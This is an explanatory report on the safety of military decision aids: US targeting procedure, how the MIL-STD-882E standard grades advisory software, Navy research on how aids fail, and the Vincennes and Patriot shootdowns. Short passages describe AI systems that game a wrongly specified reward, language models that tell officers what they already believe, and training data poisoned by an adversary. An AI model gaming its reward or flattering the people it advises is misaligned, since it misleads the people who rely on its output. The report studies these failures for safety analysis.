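# Military decision aids that learn: autonomy, error and oversight

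## Military decision aids and how they differ from software inside weapons

A military decision aid, or decision-support system, is software that gives a person information, predictions or recommendations for a decision that the person formally makes. Decision aids date from the 1970s. *Stop Saying "AI"*, a survey of military uses of AI (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), describes how the early ones relied on intricate decision trees that developers built by hand. Some aids still follow fixed rules. For example, a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed always gives the same output for the same input. Newer aids instead use models that developers train on large numbers of examples. The models learn statistical patterns and apply them to new images, messages or phone records.

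*AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) sorts the aids by function. Descriptive aids collect and display information, such as enemy positions on a map. Predictive aids estimate something unknown. For example, Skynet, a US National Security Agency program, reportedly scored people in Pakistan on their phone records to find likely couriers for terrorist groups. Prescriptive aids recommend an action. At a British navy demonstration in 2022, software identified objects on the ground and suggested which weapon should strike which target. Many systems do more than one of these jobs.

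Aids also differ in autonomy, meaning how much of the selecting, combining and ranking of information the software does before a person sees a result. Software that displays every radar contact has little autonomy, while software that picks ten names from the records of a million people has a great deal, although neither fires a weapon.

### From sensor data to a commander's approval

Most concern about decision aids centres on targeting, which means choosing and prioritising targets and matching a response to each. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Marine Air-Ground Task Force Targeting* (2025) divides the targeting cycle into six phases. The commander sets objectives. Staff develop and prioritise targets, then analyse which weapons or other means would suit each one and estimate the collateral damage. The commander decides and assigns forces, units plan and carry out the mission, and analysts assess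 the result.

A building or person enters the targeting cycle as a nomination with an electronic folder, which analysts fill with intelligence. Once the folder meets a set standard, the nomination moves to a candidate list, and a designated official decides whether to validate it as a target. Deliberate targeting is planned days or weeks ahead. Dynamic targeting deals, often within hours, with targets that appear too late for such planning, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2018) divide it into the steps find, fix, track, target and engage. The Marine Corps applies the same general standards of rigour to both, but accepts that staff may know less about a dynamic target when they strike it.

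Validation does not establish that an attack is lawful. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* requires a legal assessment before any engagement in an armed conflict, and three duties matter most here. Distinction requires attackers to direct force only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. The duty to take precautions in attack requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target and limit harm to civilians.

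Software can be used at almost any of these points. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, follows one recommendation through the process in *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*. The story is fictional, so it can't show how often anything happens, but Airwars based it on types of software that militaries already use.

1. **Selecting.** Algorithms scan satellite images for changes and flag twelve sites in a month. At one, a disused community centre, trucks come and go. Software logs every phone that enters the area.
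2. **Translating and matching.** A phone sends a text. The system intercepts and translates it, and the words "launching soon" set off an emergency procedure. The analyst doesn't speak the dialect and the duty translator is away. The system matches the phone to a man of 30, Christo.
3. **Fusing and estimating.** An algorithm combines call records, social media links and facial recognition data into a score from 1 to 10 for the likelihood that Christo belongs to the opposing army. Christo scores seven. The system classifies everyone at seven or above as a member.
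4. **Review.** The analyst has three minutes to check the evidence, gets through part of it and confirms the classification. Command signs off and sends a surveillance drone.
5. **Classifying again.** The drone's vision software labels the objects at the site as crates and the people as military-aged males. The analyst concludes that the crates hold weapons material, and an urgent recommendation to strike follows.

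By the time a person considers Christo's case, the software has chosen the site, rendered the message, supplied the name and distinguished civilians from combatants. Small error rates add up over several steps. If five steps were each right 95% of the time, and their errors were independent, all five would be right only about 77% of the time. Not every error would change the outcome, but an analyst with three minutes is unlikely to find one that does.

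Militaries scored targets before machine learning existed. Marine Corps staff rate potential targets by hand from 1 to 10 on criteria such as how much losing the target would damage a network and how easily they can recognise it. Staff can explain these scores to each other, but they may have no comparable explanation for a score of 7 that a model derives from thousands of phone records.

### How an aid changes after approval

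An aid is adaptive if its behaviour changes after the military has approved it. The change can come from new data, different thresholds, retraining or replacement of the underlying model. The evidence that these occur in the field is much stronger for some than for others.

Decision aids routinely receive new data. MetaConstellation, a platform from the US company Palantir, draws on satellites, radar, acoustic sensors, ship transponders and social media posts, and updates its picture as their data changes. In the Airwars story, one more phone call could raise a man's score from six to seven without anyone changing the code.

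Moving the threshold from seven to six would have a wider effect, because it would reclassify, on the same day, everyone who scores six. According to Wood and colleagues, Palantir advertises alerts in MetaConstellation that go off under conditions the user sets. If the alerts work this way, an operator can change what the system reports without an engineer or a new round of testing. However, the vendor's description does not show how soldiers use the feature.

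Retraining means adjusting the model itself on new examples. The usual reason is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it processes in use. Wood and colleagues give the example of software that analyses intercepted speech, which may flag a harmless local expression as suspicious if its training didn't cover the dialect. They describe retraining in changing conditions as a potential advantage of trained aids. Nadibaidze and colleagues report that constant retraining on better data was an aim of Project Maven, which the Pentagon set up in 2017 to find objects in drone video. Neither account establishes how often anyone retrains a fielded model or who approves the new version. On this evidence, aids that update themselves continuously during an operation are still a proposal.

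Replacing the whole model is the best documented of the four. The Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that US forces use to analyse intelligence and support targeting, for a time used Claude, Anthropic's large language model (software that generates and summarises text). Fortune (2026) reported that Claude had been the only such model authorised for classified settings. Anthropic refused to let the military use it for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. In early 2026 President Trump ordered the government to stop using the company's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. In September the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that all the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago", Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

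So a central component of a system in daily use changed because of a contract dispute, not a test result. Michael said that Maven users liked newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT "a lot better" and found xAI's Grok much faster. Shyam Sankar, technology chief of Palantir, which sells the system, said the switch had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Neither he nor Michael gave an error rate, and user preference and speed are weak substitutes for one. Each model fails in its own ways, as Scientific American pointed out in its coverage of the transition, and an operator who has learned where one model tends to err has to start again with the next.

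Only some learned changes affect safety. *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2022), a paper on software that reconfigures itself, treats learning and safety as separate questions. If the software can only choose among safe options, learning may make it slower or less reliable but can't make it dangerous. The same test works for decision aids, so a model that learns to lay out a supply report more clearly needs less scrutiny than one that learns a new pattern for classifying people as combatants.

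### How this differs from software inside a weapon

Embedded safety-critical software sits inside a weapon or vehicle and directly controls a physical function whose failure can injure or kill, such as arming a warhead or steering a missile. A decision aid produces information. Nadibaidze and colleagues note that aids are not inherently weapons, since they need no connection to anything that turns their output into physical action. This is the most obvious difference, and it largely explains why safety rules written for weapons tend not to cover decision aids. But it is the least useful difference for judging risk, because a wrong coordinate can kill people whether software sends it straight to the missile or an officer trusts it and passes it on.

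The tasks also differ in how precisely they can be specified. Engineers can write down in advance when a warhead should arm, then test the code against that specification. They have no comparable specification for "find the people who are probably fighters", let alone for "recommend a proportionate response". *ARMOR 2025* (2026), which tests language models against military doctrine, found them more reliable at picking out facts in a scenario, such as signs of hostile intent, than at weighing competing values or applying proportionality under uncertainty. The difference is a matter of degree. An aircraft range calculator is a decision aid with a precise specification, while the South Korean Cheongeom anti-tank missile carries an algorithm trained on more than 800,000 image frames to pick out targets, a task that is hard to specify fully.

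Software inside a weapon can often fail into a safe state. For example, a missile can stay unarmed if its sensor breaks. It is much harder to define a safe state for a decision aid. Israel's Alchemist system sent warnings of possible attacks to unit commanders' tablets. If a system like that stops sending warnings, troops may assume that no attack is coming. If it warns them too readily, they may fire on people who pose no threat. A stricter threshold for warnings reduces false alarms but misses more real attacks.

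An error in an aid can also spread across many decisions. A fault in embedded code is repeated in every missile of a given type, but people can see when a missile goes astray. A wrong entry in a shared database looks like any other entry, and people in several headquarters may build on it. The problem is worse when more people use the same system, and more than 100,000 personnel use the Maven Smart System, a Pentagon official said in September 2026 (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The platform has also replaced "six, eight, ten" older analysis systems, according to the Pentagon's AI chief (Croxton 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). Having fewer systems makes maintenance easier but leaves fewer independent sources that might contradict a mistaken result.

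Finally, a person completes the action and may catch the aid's error, which is the main argument for treating aids more leniently than weapons. But people make predictable mistakes with machines. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what the machine did not flag. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. Wood and colleagues argue that autonomous weapons with narrow tasks mostly raise questions of reliability, whereas aids also raise the problem of how the presentation of a recommendation sways the person reading it. Testing the software alone therefore can't show how safe an aid is. The relevant measure is the combined error rate, which is the share of final decisions that are wrong after a person has accepted or rejected the advice.

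### Where the line blurs

The distinction between decision aids and software inside weapons is weakest where a recommendation goes straight to the people who fire. Ukraine's GIS Arta assigns missions to artillery based on optimised factors. Nadibaidze and colleagues list it under description and analysis, but for a gun crew, an assigned mission is much closer to an order than to a description. The crew still loads and fires. Whether anyone in that chain reassesses the target depends on procedure and how much time they have, not on the software.

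Intelligence staff do an estimated 85 to 90% of the work of targeting, so an aid that seems remote from combat, such as a program that only summarises reports, may shape a strike several steps later. Wood and colleagues observe that a system for processing intelligence and a system for nominating targets can make exactly the same mistake, and that only the significance of the output differs. A label such as "analysis tool" is therefore a poor guide to how much testing an aid needs. What people do with the output and how many checks remain after they receive it are better guides.

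### The case for decision aids

The strongest practical argument for these systems is the volume of data. By 2019 US drones in the Middle East had gathered more than four million hours of video. Analysts had previously examined such video by eye, but one analyst watching for 2,000 hours a year would need more than 2,000 years to see all of it once. Without software, most of that footage would go unwatched, including footage that shows civilians near a target. Analysts also tire, while software applies the same criteria at the end of a night shift as at the start, which is an advantage as long as the criteria are sound.

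Better information could also save civilian lives. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which Nadibaidze and colleagues quote, accepts that faster and broader analysis "may enable better decisions by humans" and reduce risks to civilians. Decision aids can help staff estimate the damage a strike would do to a power plant, or warn people in the strike's path so they can leave. Ukraine uses Palantir software to plan landmine clearance. Ukrainian officials also credit data analysis with helping their army liberate several cities, although they have an interest in saying so and many other things contributed.

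Whether civilians benefit from a targeting aid depends on how commanders use the time it saves. They can check each target more carefully or strike more targets. With language models in Maven, the US military could process five times as many targets a day, according to GZERO Media's *The Anthropic-Pentagon fallout, explained* (2026). If the same number of people reviewed those targets, they would have a fifth as much time for each one.

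## How the US system safety standard grades software that only advises

The US military's general safety standard, MIL-STD-882, covers software that only informs people as well as software that controls machinery. Advisory software usually requires less analysis and testing, on the grounds that a person can catch its mistakes.

The current edition is MIL-STD-882E with Change 1, dated September 2023. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), still listed it as the latest in mid-2026. The method for software comes from the original text of 882E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012). Change 1 added civilian harm to what engineers should consider, but none of the edits listed in Hales's *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (2023) alters the software tables.

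### Severity and control

Engineers first rate how bad an accident could be. A catastrophic accident could kill someone, disable someone totally and permanently, or cost at least $10 million. A critical one could cause permanent partial disability, put three or more people in hospital, or cost at least $1 million. A marginal accident could make someone miss days of work, and a negligible one would not. A single death is enough for the top rating, so a fault that could kill one soldier gets the same rating as one that could kill a hundred civilians.

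For hardware, engineers combine severity with probability. They can use the records of similar valves to estimate how often a valve will fail. Software has no such record because most of it is specific to one application. The standard therefore replaces probability with the software's degree of control. The table shows the grade for each of the five control categories at each level of severity.

| Control category | What the software does | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
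|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hardware, and nobody and nothing can intervene in time | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls hardware but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to act, or displays information that calls for an immediate, predetermined action by the operator | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that need someone or something else to complete them, or produces safety-critical information for critical decisions; each hazard has several independent safeguards | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
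| 4. Influential | Produces safety-related information for an operator's decisions, but the operator need not act to avoid an accident | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls safety-significant hardware nor provides safety-significant information | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The grade, called the software criticality index, sets the minimum work:

- **Index 1:** analyse the requirements (what the software must do), the architecture (how its parts fit together), the detailed design and the code, and test safety in depth.
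- **Index 2:** the same, without the analysis of the code.
- **Index 3:** analyse only the requirements and architecture, and test safety in depth.
- **Index 4:** test safety, with no set analysis.
- **Index 5:** nothing further.

A program manager can leave this work undone, but must then record the software's contribution to risk as high for index 1, serious for index 2, medium for index 3 or low for index 4. The responsible authority must formally accept that risk. A representative of the users must also agree before a high or serious risk is accepted, but not a medium one. Software with a lower grade therefore requires less work, and that work is easier to skip.

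Engineers grade each function of a system separately. Under the armed services' guide to applying the standard, *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities, 2018), they list every function and work out what would happen if it were missing, malfunctioned, or ran out of order or at the wrong time. They then assign the function a severity based on the worst of these consequences.

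### The same hazard, graded twice

Suppose software mistakes a bus full of civilians for a troop carrier, and a missile destroys the bus. The severity is catastrophic whether the software or a person launches the missile.

In the first version, the software classifies the bus and launches the missile by itself, too fast for anyone to stop it. This puts the software in category 1, so the index is 1. The developer has to analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and test it in depth.

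The second version uses the same model, which still mistakes the same buses for troop carriers, but the software shows its classification to an officer, who launches the missile. If the officer also has live video, an observer's report and enough time to compare them, the software fits category 3. The index is then 2, and the developer no longer has to analyse the code. If the assessors instead judge the software merely influential, the index is 3, and the developer does not have to analyse the detailed design either.

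Category 4 fits poorly here because it covers "safety-related" information, a term the Department of Defense reserves for accidents of marginal or negligible severity. But the matrix has a cell for catastrophic hazards in category 4, so assessors can still use the category.

Software that only advises doesn't always get a lower grade. A display that warns a crew to release decoys at once against an incoming missile belongs in category 2, because the crew must immediately carry out a set response. If the hazard is catastrophic, the display's index is 1, the same as for software that acts alone.

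Even the checks required at index 1 may miss the main source of error in a learned model. A neural network's behaviour comes from millions of numbers set during training, so the code that runs it can be short and correct while the model is badly wrong. A code review can confirm that the software multiplies those numbers properly, but it can't show whether the training examples included enough buses.

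### When the aid supplies most of what the reviewer sees

The lower grade assumes that a competent person has the time and independent information to catch the error. Category 3 makes most of this explicit by calling for redundant sources of safety-significant information and a response within the time available. The standard leaves the person's competence largely to training.

The analyst in the Airwars story, who had three minutes and relied on the system for nearly all the evidence, fails this test. A second screen would not have helped if it drew on the same intercepted message, because it would have shown the same mistake rather than independent evidence.

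So that aid does not meet the definition of category 3, but it doesn't fit the stricter categories either. Category 1 and the first half of category 2 cover software that controls hardware, which an aid may not do. The second half of category 2 covers predetermined actions, but approving a strike is a judgement. No category clearly covers a recommendation that someone must judge but cannot check. Assessors have to choose the nearest one, and for a catastrophic hazard their choice can move the index from 1 to 3.

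The safer reading is that a reviewer without independent information is not a safeguard, so the aid should get the same grade as software that acts alone. The standard's ranking of ways to reduce risk supports this. A design that removes the hazard comes first, followed by other design changes, engineered safety devices and warning devices. Signs, procedures, training and protective equipment come last, and programmes should avoid relying on these alone for catastrophic or critical hazards. Review by an analyst who has only the aid's own screen and a checklist is a procedure, so it belongs in this last group.

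One good reply is that human review can stop many of the aid's errors. If reviewers stop nine in ten wrong recommendations, only a tenth reach the final decision, although experiments on combined error rates show how much that share can vary. Another is that resources are limited, which is partly why Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities want the strictest work reserved for the most critical functions. A large intelligence platform has many functions, and reviewing every line of code behind a map menu would take time that engineers could spend checking how the system identifies people.

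But the standard grades functions separately, so a programme can give the strictest treatment to the function that classifies people without giving it to the map menu. That weakens the objection about cost, though it doesn't remove it. The standard already requires programmes to validate that the safeguards they select work. A programme that claims a lower grade because of human review should have to show that reviewers catch the aid's errors with the time and information they will have in the field.

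### Whether targeting tools go through the standard

On paper, the US system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, should apply to software that only advises. It defines a system broadly enough to include software, data and people. A Pentagon instruction on engineering, DoDI 5000.88, directs lead systems engineers to apply the standard to hazards from the systems they build, according to *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)*, a briefing by two Pentagon engineering officials (DeLuca and Vega, 2024).

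Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities warn that if the contract's statement of work leaves out the developer's safety tasks, the programme will probably fall short of the services' requirements. Misidentified targets raise a separate problem, because the standard deals with mishaps, meaning events that cause unintentional death, injury or damage. An officer who approves a strike on a misidentified man intends to kill him but is mistaken about who he is, so assessors could argue either way about whether the death is a mishap.

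Change 1 makes it easier to count such a death because its definition of civilian harm includes civilian deaths from military operations. But the instruction that led to the change was about weapons. Hales quotes its examples of features for safety reviews to consider: making a weapon safe, aborting after launch and adjusting the explosive yield. These features would not correct a wrong name on a target list.

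In the briefing *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, Mutuel (2024) reports that the safety office at the Army's Aviation and Missile Command expects requests to release AI systems to soldiers, from ones that assist human decisions to ones that make decisions a person can override. Release requires a safety certification, and Mutuel calls the current requirements "likely not adapted to AI-enabled systems".

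None of this shows that anyone has graded a target-recommendation tool under 882E. DeLuca and Vega list AI-enabled targeting tools among the areas where engineering could reduce civilian harm, but they don't describe a safety grade for one. It is unclear whether the Maven Smart System has a criticality index and, if so, which functions the index covers.

The Pentagon has known about the gap since at least January 2021. Green (2023), in *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/ Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems*, quotes the cover letter from that month for a draft successor, 882F. The letter called the existing guidance on machine learning "woefully lacking" and noted that software safety analysis had long presumed deterministic software, which always gives the same output for the same input. The draft was to have a separate criticality matrix and index for AI, but both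 were unfinished.

A working group then looked for a civilian standard to use instead. It found 31 candidates and judged one viable, but rejected that one at the end of 2022, partly because the standard gave too little guidance on analysing hardware, software and people together. DeLuca and Vega (2024) report in *MIL-STD-882E* that specialists had identified 62 gaps in 882E by October 2024. The Air Force would prepare 882F if the working group recommended a revision and a senior council approved it.

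Mutuel proposes adding system-theoretic process analysis. Analysts first decide which losses they want to prevent, including harm to noncombatants. They map who and what controls each part of the operation, then look for actions or omissions that would be unsafe in context. These include failing to take a needed action, taking one that shouldn't be taken, acting at the wrong time, and stopping too early or too late. Finally, the analysts work out why each might happen.

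For example, an officer watching a delayed video feed might approve a strike on a building after civilians have moved into it. The software has run as specified and no part has broken, so an analysis that looks only for failures could miss the problem. The Army office tried the method on its future helicopter programme and found missing interfaces. Mutuel presents it as a partial solution, which seems right, because the method can reveal that an officer needs fresher information but can't determine how often a model will misread an image.

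### The Naval Postgraduate School study

The most detailed work on how such aids can fail comes from the Naval Postgraduate School in California. Bonnie Johnson, a systems engineer there, led a year-long study for the Navy. *Human-Machine Weapons Engagement Decisions* (Johnson, Miller and colleagues, 2021) summarises it. The researchers reviewed the literature, talked to experts and built scenarios in which future AI systems would help crews decide whether to use weapons. They traced possible failures in these scenarios to their causes. Johnson developed an overall taxonomy, and students studied decision risk, trust, data management and aids for air and missile defence.

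This was mostly a desk study of future systems, so it can show how an aid might fail but not how often aids in service fail. Its main conclusion is that AI brings new and potentially dangerous risks whose root causes may be hard to detect, predict and prevent.

Johnson and colleagues give three reasons. AI systems are non-deterministic, complex and adaptive. They depend on large amounts of data that must be representative, secure and free of bias. And they work safely only if operators trust them to the right degree. The first reason is a little too broad, since a trained model that nobody updates can return the same output for the same input every time. Even then, engineers often can't predict that output by reading the code.

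In *Safety in AI-Enabled Warfare Decision Aids*, Johnson (2022) classifies the ways these aids can fail. Their output may be wrong, biased or uncertain. Operators may trust an aid too much, lose trust in it or ignore it. An adversary may take over the system, feed it corrupt data or shut it down. The root causes before deployment include mislabelled data, missing or rare scenarios, weak validation and the wrong choice of algorithm. After deployment, they include errors in live data, situations too complex for the system, operator mistakes and attacks.

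The list mixes very different kinds of causes, and some could go in either half. Overfitting, for example, happens during training, when a model learns its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. Johnson, however, puts it after deployment, when users would suffer from it. The taxonomy is useful because it includes people and adversaries, which a review of the code alone would miss.

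In a student project, *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management*, Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues (2021) examined three scenarios in air and missile defence. In one, a ship defends itself with a decision aid trained on flawed data. They traced how the same flaw could lead the crew either to fail to stop a hostile attack or to attack something that isn't hostile.

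A second project, whose results Johnson reports, shows why a single accuracy figure is a poor measure of safety. Daniel Edwards, also a student at the school, simulated a ship using a laser against a swarm of drones. The crew could shoot either the closest drone or the armed one first. Edwards trained three types of model to predict whether the ship would win.

One of the models predicted the outcome correctly in 33 of 34 simulations (97%) when the crew shot the armed drone first, and in 27 of 35 (77%) when it shot the closest. The single error in the first set was a predicted win that ended in a loss. All eight errors in the second set were predicted losses that ended in wins, which might lead a commander to be needlessly careful. These samples are too small to rank the tactics or the models, but they show that the kind of error matters as well as the number.

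The models' accuracy should also be compared with that of a rule that always predicts victory. Shooting the armed drone first won 100 of 112 simulated battles, so this rule would have been right 89% of the time for that tactic. Another of the three models was right 79% of the time for the same tactic.

### How learned aids go wrong

**Bad or stale data.** A model learns from its training examples, including their mistakes. If analysts have labelled fishing boats as patrol boats, the model will learn to do the same, and a test that uses the same labels will count its errors as correct answers. Stale data was once accurate, such as a record that still shows a bridge as a military supply route months after the army has moved elsewhere. Good code and a well-trained model don't help if the record is wrong. Cruz and colleagues warn of training data that is "faulty, old, or meaningless".

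The data can also be accurate but come from the wrong place or time, a problem called distribution shift. Suppose an aid flags 95% of hostile vehicles and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. In an area where 1,000 of 10,000 vehicles are hostile, it flags 950 correctly and 180 wrongly, so 84% of its warnings are right. The military then moves the aid to an area where only 100 of 10,000 vehicles are hostile. There it flags 95 correctly and 198 wrongly, so only 32% of its warnings are right, even though the model and its two error rates haven't changed. In a real deployment the error rates would probably get worse, since the vehicles, roads and weather would also differ.

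**A wrongly specified objective.** Training adjusts a model to score well on some measure, and developers may choose the wrong one. Green gives the example of an office cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and could earn the reward by covering its camera. A targeting model could fail less obviously. If developers train it on the targets that analysts approved in the past, it learns to predict what analysts will approve rather than who is a combatant. It would repeat the analysts' mistakes and might still score very well in tests that compare it with their decisions.

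Large language models can learn to support the view implied in a question, a problem missing from Johnson's 2022 list. Developers train them partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people often give high ratings to answers that agree with them. An officer who asks for evidence that a convoy is hostile may get a persuasive case, and a colleague who asks whether it might be civilian may get an equally persuasive case for that. This is particularly bad in an aid meant to provide a second opinion, because the officer may take the agreement as confirmation. How often this happens in military use is not publicly known.

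An opponent may deliberately corrupt a decision aid by adding false examples to its training data, deceiving its sensors or breaking into the system. Accidental errors are often scattered, but an opponent can choose the mistake and the moment that would do the most damage. An opponent may also deceive several sources at once, so that the reviewer sees no conflict between them.

### The proposed mitigations

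Johnson groups the remedies into four strategies. The first is inherently safe design, which means building models their designers can interpret and removing variables that don't cause the outcome. The second, safety reserves, adds a margin through more thorough training and validation of the data. Both address causes that arise before deployment, especially bad data, but neither can guarantee that the enemy will behave as expected from the data.

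The third strategy is to let the system fail safely. Operators should be able to override the aid, and the aid should detect unfamiliar situations, warn the operator and return control. Johnson calls this self-monitoring "metacognition". If it worked, it would help most with distribution shift. But a model can assign high confidence to a wrong answer, and its uncertainty estimates may fail in the same unfamiliar conditions as its predictions.

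Returning control to a human also takes time. Johnson and colleagues accept that a crew with very little time to respond to a threat may need a more automated mode to defend itself. The human fallback is therefore weakest in the fastest engagements, where crews also have the strongest reason to use an aid.

The fourth strategy is procedural and consists of audits, training, posted warnings and continuing evaluation. Audits and evaluation can catch changes that appear only after deployment, but someone needs the authority to withdraw the aid. Training and posted warnings are among the measures that 882E ranks last, and they do little to help an operator who can't see the evidence behind a recommendation.

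The Navy has also worked on turning such remedies into specific tasks. Green describes guidelines by Bruce Nagy, an engineer at the Navy's weapons centre at China Lake. They set out fourteen tasks covering requirements, architecture, algorithm design, code and testing. The more confidence a function needs, the more of these tasks its developers perform. This keeps the basic method of 882E while giving developers questions written for AI. Green's example is a pair of delivery robots and their route planners, a much easier case than an aid that identifies which people look like combatants.

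## The Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns

Aegis, a combat system on US Navy warships, and Patriot, a US Army air and missile defence system, used rules written by engineers, with no machine learning. Both also control missiles, so they are more than decision aids. But their operators depend on them for information, and crews killed airline passengers in 1988 and friendly aircrew in 2003 because they misidentified what they were tracking. Investigators later worked out much of how that happened.

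### What Aegis recorded and what the crew believed

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai. The flight left 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. About seven minutes after takeoff, two missiles from the Vincennes destroyed the plane, killing all 290 people on board.

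The main source is the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty. His team had the ship's data tapes, which recorded Aegis's data on the aircraft second by second. The airliner climbed steadily to 13,500 feet at about 380 knots and stayed inside its air corridor, a little over three nautical miles from the centre line. But the crew believed an F-14 fighter was diving towards them and speeding up. After the shootdown they reported that the aircraft had been at 7,800 feet and descending, at 445 knots.

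The misidentification of Flight 655 began with an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal. IFF equipment sends a radio query to an aircraft, whose transponder answers with a code. Military and civilian aircraft both use Mode III codes, but only military aircraft use Mode II. Flight 655 sent only Mode III. But the identification operator saw a Mode II code, 1100, on a separate IFF display, and the crew had intelligence that Iranian F-14s used that code.

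The Mode II code probably came from a different aircraft. The IFF display picked up replies from one area at a time, and the operator had set it to Bandar Abbas. The area did not follow the aircraft he had selected. He had to move it by hand, and he left it there for almost 90 seconds. Atmospheric conditions carried radio signals unusually far, so a reply from a military aircraft on the ground could have reached the ship. The operator attributed the code to the airliner and announced a possible F-14. The main Aegis system never linked a Mode II code to the flight. A second operator, the tactical information coordinator, queried the aircraft again and got only Mode III, but this did not rule out an F-14.

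The altitude error is harder to explain. In their radio warnings to the aircraft, operators on the Vincennes gave its altitude as 4,000 feet, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000, which matched the tapes. Yet in the last minute the tactical information coordinator repeatedly reported that it was descending, when his own console would have shown it climbing. Fogarty thought that the coordinator might have read out the decreasing distance to the aircraft, and that others took it for altitude. At least one operator seems to have remembered 7,800 feet as an earlier reading, but the airliner passed through that height 33 seconds after the missile hit it.

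A change of track number may also have confused the crew. Aegis labels each radar contact with a number, which operators use to call up its data. Flight 655's number changed from 4474 to 4131. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) recounts a reconstruction by naval officer Kristen Dotterway, in which Aegis automatically switched to the number that a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, had given the airliner. The old number then passed to a US Navy plane that was landing on an aircraft carrier. Anyone who asked about 4474 would have heard about the Navy plane, which really was descending.

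Fogarty concluded that no mix-up of tracks had occurred, but he had ruled out only the possibility that two aircraft shared the number 4131. His timeline shows an operator calling up track 4474 for five seconds, about two minutes before the launch. By then that number belonged to an aircraft 110 nautical miles to the south-east, flying at 448 knots, close to the speed the crew later reported for the airliner. This fits Dotterway's account but doesn't establish that the operator passed that aircraft's figures on.

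The crew also had reasons to expect an attack. Intelligence had warned of one around the 4 July holiday, and Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas. In the previous month, US ships in the area had challenged aircraft by radio 150 times. Of these challenges, 125 were to Iranian military aircraft and only two were to airliners, although more than a thousand commercial flights crossed the region each week.

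### The captain's decision and the inquiry's conclusions

Seven minutes and five seconds passed between the first detection and the decision to fire. The captain, Will Rogers, knew of a possible threat for about three minutes and 40 seconds of that time, and he was mostly occupied with the gunboats. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and the ship turned to aim the other, so sharply that books and loose equipment fell off the consoles. The first report of a descent came only 20 to 30 seconds before Rogers decided to fire.

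The large screens that the senior officers watched could not show altitude in real time, so it appeared only on small text readouts at individual consoles. Rogers did not normally use his readout and relied on his air warfare adviser. The adviser passed on reports that the aircraft was descending without checking the readout directly in front of him. "I had no reason to doubt them," he testified. One officer called out that the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge the warning.

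Flight 655 never answered the warnings, and Rogers took its silence as evidence that it was hostile. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably not listening to the distress frequency because he was busy with the climb and with air traffic control. The warnings also did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for.

The captain of the USS Sides, about 18 miles away, saw the same aircraft at 11,000 feet and judged it no threat. This suggests the available data could support the right conclusion. But the airliner wasn't heading for his ship, so he had less to fear from a mistake.

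Admiral William Crowe, Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, initially repeated the crew's version to the public, saying that the plane had been diving, outside its normal corridor, at more than 500 miles per hour. Fogarty's findings contradicted him on all three points, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. He attributed the misreading largely to stress and to "scenario fulfillment", the unconscious distortion of evidence to fit expectations. He found no culpable conduct, recommended no discipline and held that Iran shared responsibility because it had let an airliner fly towards a battle. Fogarty's team belonged to the military it was investigating, and it had neither the airliner's flight recorder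 nor its wreckage.

Two senior officers who reviewed the findings disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought that the final report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted that it was decisive, since an attacker at 13,000 feet could still have hit the ship. He added that even without the F-14 label, the crew would have treated the contact as "unidentified assumed hostile". Crist's reading is more convincing. Although a correct altitude would not have proved the aircraft harmless, Fogarty listed altitude among the most useful signs that an aircraft has no hostile intent, and Rogers had already held fire once, at 20 miles, because other evidence was missing.

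### The Tornado

Shortly before three in the morning on 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A US Patriot battery was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Its software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and showed it heading straight for the battery. The battery's crew fired in self-defence and killed both men on board the Tornado.

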